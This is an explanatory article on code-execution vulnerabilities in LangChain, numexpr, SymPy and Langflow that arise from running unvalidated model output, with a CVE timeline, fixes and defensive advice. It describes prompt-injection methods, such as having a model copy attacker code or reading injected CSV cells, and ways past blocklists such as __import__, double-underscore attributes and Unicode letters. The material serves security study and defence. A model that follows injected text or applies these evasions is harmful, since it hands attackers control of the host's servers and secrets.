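# Code-execution CVEs in LangChain, Vanna.AI and similar frameworks caused by running unvalidated model output

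## How a language model's output comes to be run as code

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, query a database or run a calculation unless other software does so for it. Developers who want a product with those abilities build ordinary software around the model, and many take much of that software from a framework, a library for building applications on a language model. LangChain and LlamaIndex, both for Python, are among the best known.

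From 2023 onwards, security researchers showed that several frameworks ran the model's reply as Python code without checking it. Anyone who could influence the model's input could therefore run code of their choice on the machine hosting the application. This is called remote code execution (RCE). The first well-known case was LangChain's LLMMathChain, a component for answering arithmetic questions.

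### From question to interpreter

The frameworks ran this code on purpose. Language models in 2022 and 2023 were fairly good at writing short programs but unreliable at arithmetic, and no model can add up figures it hasn't been given. Framework developers therefore had the models write code for the frameworks to run. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The framework inserts the user's question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap in it, and sends the completed prompt to the model. The model returns code, and the framework runs it and passes the result back to the web page.

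A toy version, invented here, fits in a few lines:

```python
template = ("Write Python code that answers the question. "
            "Put the answer in a variable called result.\n"
            "Question: {question}")

question = "How many minutes are there in 37 weeks?"  # from a visitor
prompt = template.format(question=question)
reply = ask_model(prompt)       # "result = 37 * 7 * 24 * 60"

scope = {}
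exec(reply, scope)
print(scope["result"])          # 372960
```

The function exec takes a string and runs it as a program. The function eval evaluates a string as a single expression and returns its value. Both are sinks, which are points in a program where data takes effect.

The developer of this toy program trusts the visitor to type a question and the model to answer with arithmetic. But the prompt puts the visitor's words in the same string as the developer's instructions, and the model's reply depends on the whole string, so the reply deserves no more trust than the visitor does. If the program only printed the reply, a bad reply would just be a bad answer. Instead, the program passes it to exec, which runs it as code with all the program's rights. That code can read the server's environment variables, where, as Liu and colleagues point out, most of these applications keep the secret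 keys through which their use of the model is billed.

The empty dictionary, `scope`, does not restrict what the code can do, because exec adds Python's built-in functions to any dictionary that lacks them, including the function that imports other modules. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on a component of Langflow, a tool for assembling language-model applications, describes a flaw with the same cause. The component offered a short list of permitted modules, but the built-in functions let code reach everything else.

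### Prompt injection, and plain mistakes

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, divides it into direct and indirect injection. OWASP (2023) says direct injections overwrite the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), while indirect ones manipulate inputs from external sources. In a direct injection against the toy program, the visitor uses the question box to ask for some other program.

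Indirect injection is harder to notice because the attacker never has to visit the application. For example, if an application answers questions about spreadsheets, the framework might copy the first few rows into the prompt to give the model the column names. A sentence in one of those cells then reaches the model along with the user's question. The user may be innocent and may have received the file from the attacker. Web pages can also carry injected instructions, and Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that agents may unknowingly follow them.

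Running unvalidated model output can cause harm even without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a chat feature that turns requests into database queries. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it without checking it. Another scenario involves generated code that handles data insecurely or calls for software packages that do not exist. A model that misunderstands a request to delete some old records could do similar damage, because exec runs the code it is given whether the harm is deliberate or accidental.

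The template does not prevent this, even though it asks for code that answers the question. It is part of the model's input, so it only makes some replies more likely than others, and the toy program does not compare the reply with the request before running it. Liu and colleagues did find that long templates hinder attackers. PandasAI, a framework for questioning tables of data, surrounds the user's question with a detailed description of the table. With so much surrounding text, the model often failed or refused to write the code for a short malicious request. Rewording the request so that the model set aside the surrounding instructions overcame this. Of the sixteen live applications in which the researchers achieved RCE, seven needed no special technique, seven needed that sort of rewording, and two needed tricks in the Python code to get around restrictions on what would run.

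Filtering incoming questions has a similar weakness, because many different wordings lead the model to the same code. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that developers rely on input filters and the model's own training while overestimating how well these work. In 2026, OWASP advised assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and limiting what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

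### What the flaw is called, and where its border lies

OWASP ranked this flaw second in its 2023 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, as Insecure Output Handling, and fifth in the 2025 edition, as Improper Output Handling. Both editions define it in nearly the same way, as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. The first example in OWASP's *LLM02*, the 2023 entry, is output that goes straight into a system shell or a function such as exec or eval. The category also covers model-written database queries and web pages.

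The 2026 edition ranks it last of the ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranks are relative, so the fall is poor evidence that fewer applications run unchecked output. The ranks also do not simply follow the number of incidents. Prompt injection is still first, although OWASP concedes that it would not make the list based on raw incident counts.

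MITRE, which maintains the weakness catalogue, has had an entry for unvalidated AI output since July 2024 but discourages analysts from applying it to real vulnerabilities. Where model output goes directly into something that executes code, MITRE recommends the much older label CWE-94, code injection, because many such cases resemble second-order SQL injection, in which hostile input reaches the vulnerable component indirectly. The label describes the cause reasonably well, but readers cannot tell from it alone whether a language model was involved.

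An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is one that an attacker can exploit only through something the model produces or decides. CVE-2026-8481, in Langflow, is labelled CWE-94 and its sink is exec, as in the toy program, but it is an ordinary software flaw because the attacker submits the code directly, without involving a model. Langflow has a feature that checks whether a piece of Python is valid, and until version 1.10.1 the check ran part of that code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) explains that Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of its arguments, when the function is defined. Any logged-in user could put commands there and the server would execute them.

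To repair the flaw, Langflow's developers removed the execution step and kept a check that only compiles the code. They lost little functionality because validation never needed to run the code. A framework that answers questions by running code cannot remove execution without giving up that feature.

### What a CVE record and a CVSS score leave out

A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes these entries. NVD's *CVE-2026-8481 Detail* (2026), a typical example, gives a short description, the affected versions (1.0.0 through 1.10.0), the weakness label, the organisation that supplied the information and the publication date (17 July 2026, about two weeks after IBM's own bulletin).

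Counting CVE numbers is a bad way to count flaws. IBM's *Security Bulletin* for CVE-2026-7873 concerns the same Langflow feature and describes the same repair. IBM's *Security Bulletin* for CVE-2026-6543 also concerns that feature, for which Liu and colleagues had already obtained CVE-2023-40977 in 2023. Conversely, CVE-2023-39659 covers three separate LangChain functions.

A version range identifies the releases that contain the faulty code, but an application that uses one of those releases may never call that code, since many projects install a whole framework to use a small part of it. The upper end of the range is also correct only if the fix worked. Liu and colleagues bypassed the fix for one LlamaIndex flaw through a third-party library, and they list no CVE number for the second flaw.

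The CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 in which 9.0 and above is critical, needs the most careful reading. The figure in headlines is nearly always the base score. According to the *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the association of security teams behind the system, the base score reflects qualities of the flaw that stay constant across users' environments, and separate environmental metrics cover what is particular to one user's setup. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* adds that the base score assumes the reasonable worst case across those environments.

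This works fairly well for Langflow because it is a server. IBM's score of 9.9 reflects that an attacker can reach it over a network with little difficulty and an ordinary account. Configuration still matters a lot, though. A default setting logged visitors in automatically, so an attacker needed no account to exploit the flaw in Langflow's Python component.

A library function has no network address, so strangers can reach it only through an application that passes their text to it. The severity score of 9.8 that several LangChain flaws received therefore describes a hypothetical public application with no protection around it. The danger is much smaller for an analyst who runs the same function on a laptop with her own questions and files, or for a company that runs the code in an isolated container with no secrets in it. A public website may warrant the full 9.8. The score is the same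 in all these cases, and the application's developer, who knows which one applies, may never have read the framework's source code.

### How common the flaw proved in early surveys

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic search for these flaws and presented it at the CCS security conference in October 2024. (The counts here come from that version; a 2023 preprint has different ones.) Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at sinks such as exec and eval and traces the chain of calls backwards until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. To save time, it does not check whether an attacker's data can travel the whole route, so the researchers checked that by hand.

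The study found 51 such routes in 11 frameworks and 20 resulting vulnerabilities: 19 allowed RCE and one allowed reading and writing files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt. The other three, including the one in Langflow's code check, required a malicious file or a direct request to the server. The routes were mostly short, averaging between two and six calls depending on the framework, which suggests that the problem was not buried deep in the code.

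The researchers then looked for live applications to attack. They searched GitHub for projects using six of the vulnerable functions and app markets for products with similar descriptions, and found 51 applications. Because a model without an interpreter may produce plausible but false output, they first asked each application questions such as the hash of a random string, a long calculation that a model cannot do reliably without running code. Twenty passed this test, and the attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51, with RCE in 16 and SQL injection, meaning unauthorised database commands, in one. Fourteen of the 16 gave the researchers full control of the server.

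The researchers chose applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so the one-third success rate does not estimate how many language-model applications were vulnerable. It may also understate the danger among applications that ran model-written code, because 13 of the 34 failures were applications that malfunctioned and 10 were applications that could not execute code. Only two applications resisted attack because of protection around code execution; they ran the code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server. Attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public source code and 3 of the 27 without it, partly because attackers could read the public code and partly because nine of the 27 could not execute code.

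*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, February 2025) sorted 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects by root cause. Two researchers labelled each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. Unvalidated model output caused 24 of the 529 (4.5%), and 11 of those 24 led to code or command injection. Ordinary weaknesses, such as faulty access control or letting users reach files outside the intended folder, made up 81.5%.

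The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues included training software, vector databases and monitoring tools, most of which have no reason to run model output, and only 41 of their 529 vulnerabilities came from agent frameworks such as LangChain. The bug-bounty site huntr supplied 348 of the entries, so the proportions partly reflect what bounty hunters chose to look for. Both studies are also dated. Liu and colleagues examined LangChain 0.0.232, released in 2023, and neither count is a reliable estimate for the frameworks of 2026.

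## LangChain's LLMMathChain: CVE-2023-29374

LangChain's word for a component that builds a prompt, calls a model and acts on the reply is a chain. LLMMathChain was its chain for arithmetic, and it worked almost exactly like the toy program above. In an example from LangChain's early documentation, LangChain's *LLM Math*, a user asks for 13 raised to the power 0.3432. The model replies with two lines of Python:

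```python
import math
print(math.pow(13, .3432))
```

LangChain ran the two lines and returned their output, a number beginning with 2.4116. A sample prompt on the same page opens with "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". The chain was meant to solve that weakness.

Developers could also give the chain to an agent, a program in which the model chooses which tools to use. The chain ran a full Python interpreter, but the agent received it under the name Calculator, according to a bug report in LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2023), the log of changes to its code.

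### The exploit

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attack on LLMMathChain by the company's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Instead of a maths problem, the team entered an instruction to "repeat the following code exactly", followed by Python code. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, repeated the code, and LLMMathChain ran it. The team's code only listed the contents of a file, but nearly any other Python would have worked. An attacker only needed to be able to ask the application a question.

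Copying out a few lines of code is not an obviously harmful request, so a model is unlikely to refuse it. NVIDIA expected the prompt to work on other models with only slight changes to its wording, so switching models would have been a poor defence.

### Eleven weeks to a repair

Several people found the flaw independently of one another, and the first of them reported it in public, on LangChain's GitHub page.

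| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | First public report on GitHub |
| 13 and 17 February | Two more reports |
| Late March | NVIDIA requests a CVE number |
| 5 April | MITRE publishes CVE-2023-29374 |
| 15 April | LangChain's developers set the version number to 0.0.141 |
| 16 April | They merge the repair |
| 17 April | They set the version number to 0.0.142 |

NVIDIA requested the CVE number because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not addressed it promptly. The flaw was public on the project's GitHub page eleven weeks before a fixed version existed.

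The sources disagree about which version that was. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) gives the affected range as "through 0.0.131", while NVIDIA wrote that LangChain had fixed the exploit as of 0.0.141. Both figures look wrong. The developers merged the fix the day after they moved to 0.0.141, and the release notes in Safety's *Langchain*, a page from a company that checks Python packages for known flaws, list it under 0.0.142. The notes for 0.0.141 mention a change involving the Python interpreter, but its title suggests that it only moved the code to another module. Version 0.0.131 was probably just the newest release when someone wrote the CVE entry. LangChain was releasing a new version every day or two, and no fixed version existed yet on 5 April.

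The error matters because other databases copy these ranges. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In langchain* lists 0.0.132 as the patched version, presumably because it follows 0.0.131. A developer who trusted that entry could have upgraded to 0.0.132, seen the warning disappear and still been running the model's replies as Python.

MITRE's part of the CVE record has no severity score. The current score of 9.8 comes from an assessment that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added in February 2025, although NVIDIA was already citing the same figure in 2023. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. It recorded exploitation as "none", which deserves caution because on CISA's scale that also means no exploit is public, and NVIDIA had published one. There are no known attacks on real users, but the operator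 of a maths helper might well miss a strange question in the logs or fail to connect it with LangChain.

### A calculator in place of the interpreter

A contributor with the username vowelparrot fixed the vulnerability by replacing the chain's Python interpreter with numexpr, a library for fast calculations on large arrays of numbers, rather than trying to filter dangerous Python. The model now had to write a mathematical expression, such as `13 ** .3432`, which LangChain passed to numexpr's evaluate function.

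The contributor wrote in LangChain's log that a calculator should accept only mathematical expressions, and that tools that have to run general Python would need something else, perhaps a combination of a filter, a restricted form of Python and a container without privileges. This reasoning, which underlies allowlists, seems right, because a numerical expression doesn't need to import modules, open files or start other programs. An attacker should therefore have been limited to arithmetic. The change stopped NVIDIA's exploit from working. The chain's users lost little, since it scored the same as before on a set of maths problems, though the contributor described the set as limited. A problem that calls for a loop, such as adding up the first thousand primes, would have been harder.

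All of this depended on numexpr accepting only mathematics, and it accepted a good deal more.

### The eval inside numexpr

numexpr uses Python's eval to run an expression with placeholder objects in place of its variables. These objects record each operation, and numexpr then turns the record into fast numerical code. If the expression contains code that does something other than arithmetic, that code runs during the eval call, before any calculation begins.

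Four and a half years before LangChain adopted numexpr, Dobatymo (2018), in the GitHub post *Document that it's not safe to use evaluate() with user inputs*, shared an expression that crashed Python and explained that a variant could run arbitrary code. The maintainer, Robert McLeod, answered that numexpr called compile, which only translates code, rather than eval. Dobatymo replied with a link to the line containing eval. In July 2023, corgeman (2023) made the same request in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input*, apparently without knowing of the first. corgeman had found no mention of eval in the documentation and posted an expression that ran a system command.

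Such an expression needs no import statements or variables. Every Python value is linked to its type, and from there code can reach the other classes loaded in the program, including those that start other programs. Batchelder (2012), in *Eval really is dangerous*, had already explained how programmers' usual attempts to make eval safe, such as giving it no global variables, fail.

An attacker could therefore repeat NVIDIA's trick by asking the model to copy out an expression instead of a program. CVE-2023-39631, published on 1 September 2023, covers this attack in LangChain 0.0.245. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) gives it a score of 9.8, the same as the flaw that the switch to numexpr was supposed to fix, and notes that it is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The attack had become somewhat harder because it required knowledge of Python's internals, where any short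 script had been enough before, but that knowledge was available on public web pages.

### How numexpr's developers responded

According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, the filter McLeod added in version 2.8.5 checks each expression before it is evaluated and rejects double underscores, colons, semicolons and almost all access to object attributes. The notes also say that numexpr calls eval and that many projects seem to be using it on text from users.

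The filter was a blocklist, and in August a user pointed out a way past it in corgeman's thread. Python converts certain unusual Unicode letters into ordinary ones, but the filter looked only for the ordinary letters, so it missed an attribute name spelled with an unusual one. The demonstration called a harmless method that counts bits, but the filter was supposed to block it. The same user suggested permitting only the two legitimate attributes, the real and imaginary parts of a number. McLeod tried to write an allowlist and found it considerably harder, partly because a full stop in an expression can also be a decimal point.

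The filter also rejected legitimate expressions. The data library pandas uses numexpr internally and builds variable names with double underscores, so some ordinary pandas queries stopped working. One user stayed on versions before 2.8.5, which had no filter. McLeod (2023), in *ANN*, announced version 2.8.6 in September with adjusted rules and a setting that turns the filter off. The ordinary expression `4.0e-9*x` still failed in that version, and 2.8.7 loosened the rules again.

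McLeod thought by then that the filter would be very hard to bypass. That may be true, and nobody in the thread showed code execution against the later versions. But McLeod also explained that NumExpr was never meant to read users' input, and that replacing its parser was more work than one volunteer could take on. NumExpr's notes up to version 2.13.0 mention no replacement, so the protection still seems to be a filter in front of eval.

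LangChain's developers made numexpr an optional dependency from version 0.0.308, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), so people who installed LangChain for other purposes no longer received a library they never used. Anyone who wanted LLMMathChain still had to install numexpr, and their safety depended on which version of numexpr they installed.

One contributor to corgeman's thread, whose builds were failing because a scanner had flagged numexpr, argued that the real vulnerability was LangChain's. The contributor's reasoning was that any application that lets strangers reach eval is vulnerable, whether it calls eval directly or through a library. I would also put most of the responsibility on LangChain, since only its developers knew that the text came from a model answering strangers. However, numexpr's documentation did not mention the danger, and the 2018 warning was in an issue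 that the maintainer had closed.

LLMMathChain still exists, but LangChain's *LLMMathChain* reference page marks it as deprecated since version 0.2.13 and due for removal in 2.0.0. The page recommends building an agent with a calculator tool instead. LangChain's sample calculator for such an agent also uses numexpr.

### The same mistake with SymPy

CVE-2024-46946 concerns a later chain, LLMSymbolicMathChain, in LangChain's separate package for experimental components. The chain handled algebra, such as solving an equation for x, and passed the model's answer to sympify, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that turns text into a symbolic expression. Because sympify calls eval internally, an attacker who could steer the model's answer could again run code on the host.

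LangChain's developers had less excuse for not knowing the risk here, because SymPy's documentation warns that sympify uses eval and is unsuitable for unsanitized input. The numexpr episode had also already happened when they added the chain in October 2023.

numexpr and SymPy are both respectable scientific libraries, and both functions look like calculators from the outside: text goes in and a mathematical result comes out. Their authors used eval because Python already knows how to read `3 * (x + 2)`, which saved them from writing a parser. For a scientist typing her own formulas that is harmless. A framework developer who is looking for something safer than exec has to find out how the function reads its input, and its name won't tell them.

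A safer design parses the text without running it and accepts only numbers, named variables and listed operations. Participants in corgeman's thread proposed this for numexpr, using Python's built-in parser. But even libraries built to restrict what an expression can do may fail. CodeAnt AI's *Sandbox Escape via Insecure Expression Evaluation (CWE-94) in SimpleEval* describes CVE-2026-32640, a flaw in one such library that allowed code execution in the surrounding program and also scored 9.8.

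### NVIDIA's diagnosis and advice

The team at NVIDIA traced the root of the problem to the prompt rather than the interpreter. Security engineers normally keep instructions and data separate. A database query, for instance, can have a fixed command with marked slots, and anything a user types into a slot is treated as data. A prompt has no such protection, because the model receives instructions and data as one text. The team found the same pattern in two other LangChain chains, one that makes web requests (CVE-2023-32786) and one that queries databases (CVE-2023-32785).

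Since developers cannot restore the separation inside the prompt, most of the advice concerns what happens after the model replies. Developers should treat all model output as potentially malicious and inspect it before using it. They should also parameterise calls to outside services, so that the developer fixes the form of the call, the model supplies only values, and the program checks the type and content of those values. A calculator built this way might let the model choose an operation from a list and fill in two numbers. It would lose the ability to take arbitrary formulas, which was much of what made LLMMathChain useful.

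The remaining advice is to grant the least privilege possible. NVIDIA recommends giving each call only the rights of the least trusted party whose text is in the prompt. If an administrator asks about a web page written by a stranger, the resulting calls should have only the stranger's rights, which may be none. This would have been inconvenient for many products in 2023, but it is the only measure on the list that does not require knowing what a library does internally. An interpreter without access to secrets, files or the network would have limited the damage from exec in January 2023 and from numexpr's eval that summer.

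The team said only that LangChain's update dealt with "the specific exploit the team found". Applications need to treat model output as hostile even when they only display it. In October 2025 NVIDIA's red team was still finding applications that rendered links and images written by the model, which an attacker can use to make a user's browser send private data to the attacker's server.

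## LangChain's PALChain and the move to an experimental package

LangChain could replace the Python interpreter in LLMMathChain with a calculator, which did almost the same job. PALChain, another LangChain chain, had no such substitute because its purpose was to run whole programs that the model had written.

### Programs as reasoning steps

PAL stands for program-aided language models, a technique that Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *PAL* for solving word problems. They observed that models often split a problem into the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong, so they had the model write the steps as Python and left the calculation to the interpreter. The prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by a program but no final answer, and the model writes a program for the new question in the same format.

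One of their problems concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold ones. In the form that PALChain expects, a suitable reply would be:

```python
def solution():
    baked = 200
    sold = 93 + 39
    returned = 6
    return baked - sold + returned
```

PALChain adds a line that prints the function's result, here 74, and runs the whole text.

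OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% of a standard set of school maths problems by writing programs and 65.6% by reasoning in prose. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a much larger one, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with prose. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's prose reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic.

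"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" also used programs for questions that a calculator can't answer. To find the colour of the object to the right of a stress ball, for example, the program builds a list of objects and loops through it. Codex answered 95.1% of such questions correctly with programs, compared with 86.3% when it reasoned in prose. A fix like LLMMathChain's would have stopped PALChain from answering these questions.

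Gao and colleagues ran the programs on benchmark questions, which nobody had a reason to make malicious. LangChain's developers turned the method into a component that anyone could connect to a text box on a website.

### One flaw, four CVE numbers

Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langchain package* (2023) reproduces a simple published attack in which the attacker asks the model to import Python's operating-system module, use it to run a command, and then work out one plus one. The model writes a program that does all this, and PALChain runs it.

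CVE-2023-36258 appeared on 3 July 2023 with a score of 9.8, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023). Three more entries describe essentially the same flaw. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the first to 6 July in *CVE-2023-36188* (2023). OSV, an open vulnerability database, dates the second to 5 August in *CVE-2023-36095* (2023), which lists PALChain's two ready-made prompts, one for maths and one for coloured objects. The third, CVE-2023-38896, lists the same prompts and links to the same GitHub report and fix, according to Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution*.

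The duplicate entries disagree on the affected versions. INCIBE lists only LangChain 0.0.64 and OSV lists only 0.0.194, probably because the reporters happened to test those versions. A scanner that relied on these two entries alone would have reported every release in between as unaffected.

### The first repair

In version 0.0.236, LangChain's developers added a step that checks the model's code before it reaches the interpreter. PALChain uses Python's own parser to turn the code into a syntax tree, in which every assignment, function call and import is a separate node. If the tree contains an import statement or a call to a function on a blocklist, PALChain raises an error instead of running the code. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, the original blocklist contained system, exec, execfile and eval. Developers using PALChain could turn either check off, but both were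 on by default.

Checking the syntax tree is better than searching the text because it doesn't flag a comment that mentions `exec` or a variable named `evaluation`. The check also rejected the published attack for both its import and its call to `system`. One of the four blocked names, `execfile`, was unnecessary because LangChain only ran on Python 3, which doesn't have that function.

Vulnerability databases disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Snyk and PT Security's *PT-2023-25499 · Langchain · Langchain* (2023) give 0.0.236, the release that added the checks, while GitLab gives 0.0.247, the release that removed PALChain from the package. GitLab's answer is safer because the checks turned out to be easy to evade. But a developer who upgraded to 0.0.247, found PALChain missing, and installed it from the experimental package would have had the same code back, with no alert under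 the name langchain.

### A separate package for components with CVEs

On 21 July 2023, LangChain's co-founder, Chase (2023), copied PALChain and other vulnerable components into a new package, langchain_experimental, in *remove CVEs*. He wrote that the change made "Zero changes to functionality" and listed the vulnerabilities it addressed: two entries for PALChain, one for a chain that runs database queries written by the model, and one for a function that loads prompts from Python files. LangChain released the new package the next day and removed the original components from the main package about a week later.

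LangChain (2023) announced the change publicly on 31 July in "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental", which said that all components that had raised CVEs were now in the new package. LLMMathChain, however, stayed in the main package. The company said it moved the components because a model might pass something unsafe to other systems, by mistake or through prompt injection. LangChain had started as a highly experimental project and had accepted many such features. It now wanted a main package robust enough for production and a second one where it could keep moving quickly.

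LangChain was more open about the CVEs in an earlier GitHub post. It listed removing them from the main package among the benefits of the move, along with a smaller package and a place where contributors could try out ideas without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code.

The move reduced exposure to PALChain. Until then, everyone who installed LangChain also received PALChain and could import it from the same place as dozens of harmless chains. Afterwards, as LangChain's migration guide explained, developers who wanted it had to install a second package and change their import line. The word "experimental" appeared in both the package name and the import line, which gave those developers some notice.

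The move did not change the path from question to interpreter in applications that kept using PALChain. Researchers also had less incentive to look for the flaw, because LangChain's later bug-bounty policy excludes the experimental package. Under that policy, reports about the package are to be marked "interesting or waste of time" and published without payment. The exclusion is understandable for prototype code, but LangChain had also deliberately put its most dangerous components in that package.

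### Two more ways past the checks

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks contacted LangChain on 1 September 2023. They had found that PALChain's checks did not block `__import__`, a built-in Python function that takes a module's name as a string and loads the module. The first check ignored calls to `__import__` because they are not import statements, and the function was not among the four forbidden names. The generated code could use it to load a module for starting other programs, and then run any command on the server.

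LangChain put a warning on the package's download page a day later, but the repair took a month. Safety's *langchain-experimental* treats version 0.0.24 as the first fixed release, and LangChain (2025) dates that version to 2 October. CVE-2023-44467 appeared a week later, again with a score of 9.8, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes it as a bypass of the earlier fix. Before that repair, version 0.0.15, released six days after Palo Alto Networks' report, had introduced another flaw, code that called eval on values fetched from a database (CVE-2024-21513). Version 0.0.21 removed it later that month.

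The fix for PALChain extended its blocklist, but was bypassed in less than five months. CVE-2024-27444 covers code that reaches forbidden functions through special attributes with double-underscore names, a method that had worked against numexpr the previous summer. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists eight of these attributes, none of which the check rejected. LangChain's developers responded by adding a second blocklist, for attributes.

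| Release | What PALChain newly rejected | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| langchain 0.0.236, July 2023 | Import statements; calls to system, exec, execfile and eval | The built-in import function (CVE-2023-44467) |
| langchain_experimental 0.0.24, 2 October 2023 | Calls to the built-in import function | Special attributes (CVE-2024-27444) |
| langchain_experimental 0.0.52, 19 February 2024 | The special attributes | No further CVE for a bypass |

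The last cell is weak evidence that the third version cannot be bypassed, because LangChain offered no reward for bypassing it. The developers kept adding forbidden names, and LangChain's current source code forbids six functions and nine attributes.

The version numbers in the public records became less accurate with each new flaw. The description of CVE-2023-44467 gives the fixed version as LangChain 0.0.306, but that number belongs to the main package, which had stopped including PALChain two months earlier. GitLab's page lists versions up to 0.0.14 as affected, which misses nine vulnerable releases, and in May 2026 it still listed no solution. For the next flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) marks every version of the experimental package before 0.1.8 as affected. The package never had a 0.1 series, so that range includes fourteen releases that already contained the fix.

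### Why forbidding names doesn't work in Python

PALChain's check reads the names in a program before the program runs. What the program does depends on the objects behind those names at the moment it runs, and Python makes it easy to separate the two. A function is an ordinary value, for example, and a program can store it under another name:

```python
add_up = sum
print(add_up([93, 39]))    # 132
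```

A check that searched for calls to sum would find none here. Programs can also keep functions in a list, or look something up by a name they build while running, in which case the forbidden word may never appear in the code.

Even a check that handled all this would need a complete list of dangerous operations, and Python offers many ways to perform each one. The import statement and the import function load the same modules. The standard library has several ways to start another program, and any package on the server may add more. Liu and colleagues used such a third-party library to get past LlamaIndex's restrictions. The list must also cover whatever a future version of Python or a newly installed package adds, because an attacker needs only one method that it omits.

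The list also has to cover every kind of harm. LangChain's list targeted functions that run commands, and no version of it includes `open`, the ordinary function for reading and writing files. A program that can read a server's files can return their contents as its "answer" without running a command.

Blocking more names also limits honest users. The ban on imports rules out any program that needs Python's date library, although Gao and colleagues had shown that the technique worked on questions about dates. An allowlist would have suited the school maths problems, whose programs consist mostly of numbers, variables and arithmetic. It would still have been manageable for the coloured-object questions, which also needed loops and lists. But as programs become more general, the list of permitted operations grows, and it becomes harder to be sure that no combination of them is dangerous.

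LangChain's developers similarly acknowledge in a security note in PALChain's source code that their checks "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a proper sandbox.

### Who is responsible for isolating the code

LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* says that sandboxing Python is well known to be very hard and must happen outside the Python process in which the package runs. It therefore makes users of the code responsible for setting up the sandbox.

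There are good reasons for this position. A library runs inside the application with the application's permissions, and it cannot isolate the process it is part of. Only the application's developer knows whether the questions come from colleagues or strangers, and what secrets are on the machine. PALChain is also meant to run generated code. Python's exec runs any code a programmer gives it, and nobody treats that as a vulnerability in Python. Vanna.AI's developers later took a similar position when they responded to a report of code execution in their database-querying framework with documentation instead of a code change.

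The opposing view is that a popular library is responsible for what it does by default. A developer's blog post, *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, treats the behaviour as a bug and tells readers not to expose these chains to user input "unless you really, really know what you're doing". Most people adopt a framework because they don't want to learn how each part works, or don't have the time. PALChain ran whatever code the model returned without asking for confirmation, but a developer could easily have taken it for a harmless helper because it came in the main package with a ready-made prompt for maths questions.

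This complaint eventually received its own CVE entry, CVE-2024-38459. According to Safety's copy of the entry, the experimental package provides access to a Python interpreter "without an opt-in step". The flaw it records is the missing opt-in rather than code execution itself.

LangChain's argument about sandboxes is convincing, but it doesn't really address defaults. LangChain could have made the chain refuse to start until the developer acknowledged the danger, with no technical difficulty. It added this requirement in June 2024, more than eleven months after the first CVE. Meanwhile, its *pal_chain* documentation page had carried an unusual warning for a feature still on offer. The page stated flatly that the chain was vulnerable to arbitrary code execution and linked to the original GitHub report.

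### The opt-in, and how Langflow switched it on

Developers acknowledge the risk by turning on a setting, `allow_dangerous_code`, which is off by default. With the setting off, PALChain raises an error that explains the risk and names the setting. In *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, LangChain's Yurtsev applied the same rule to the package's agents for answering questions about tables of data. He wanted to make it obvious that these agents relied on a Python interpreter, which they give the model as a tool. Version 0.0.61, released on 14 June 2024, was the first with the opt-in.

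This protects developers who might use the chain without realising what it does, but only until they turn the setting on. PALChain then applies the same blocklists as before, runs the code in the same way, and cannot detect whether it is running in a sandbox.

The opt-in also depends on the same person turning it on and deciding how to deploy the application. That was not the case in Langflow, an application-building tool whose CSV Agent uses LangChain's agent to answer questions about a CSV file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, versions before 1.8.0 hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code=True`. Langflow's developers presumably did this because the agent would not start without it.

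Langflow's users therefore never saw LangChain's warning. Corgea's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* describes the intended use, in which someone connects a chat input, a chat output and a model to the CSV Agent. Nothing in this setup suggests that it can run code, but anyone who could type into the chat could use prompt injection to run Python and system commands on the server. An attacker might also be able to put the injection in the CSV file, because LangChain's table agent has an option to copy the first rows of the data, five by default, into the prompt.

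### The package today

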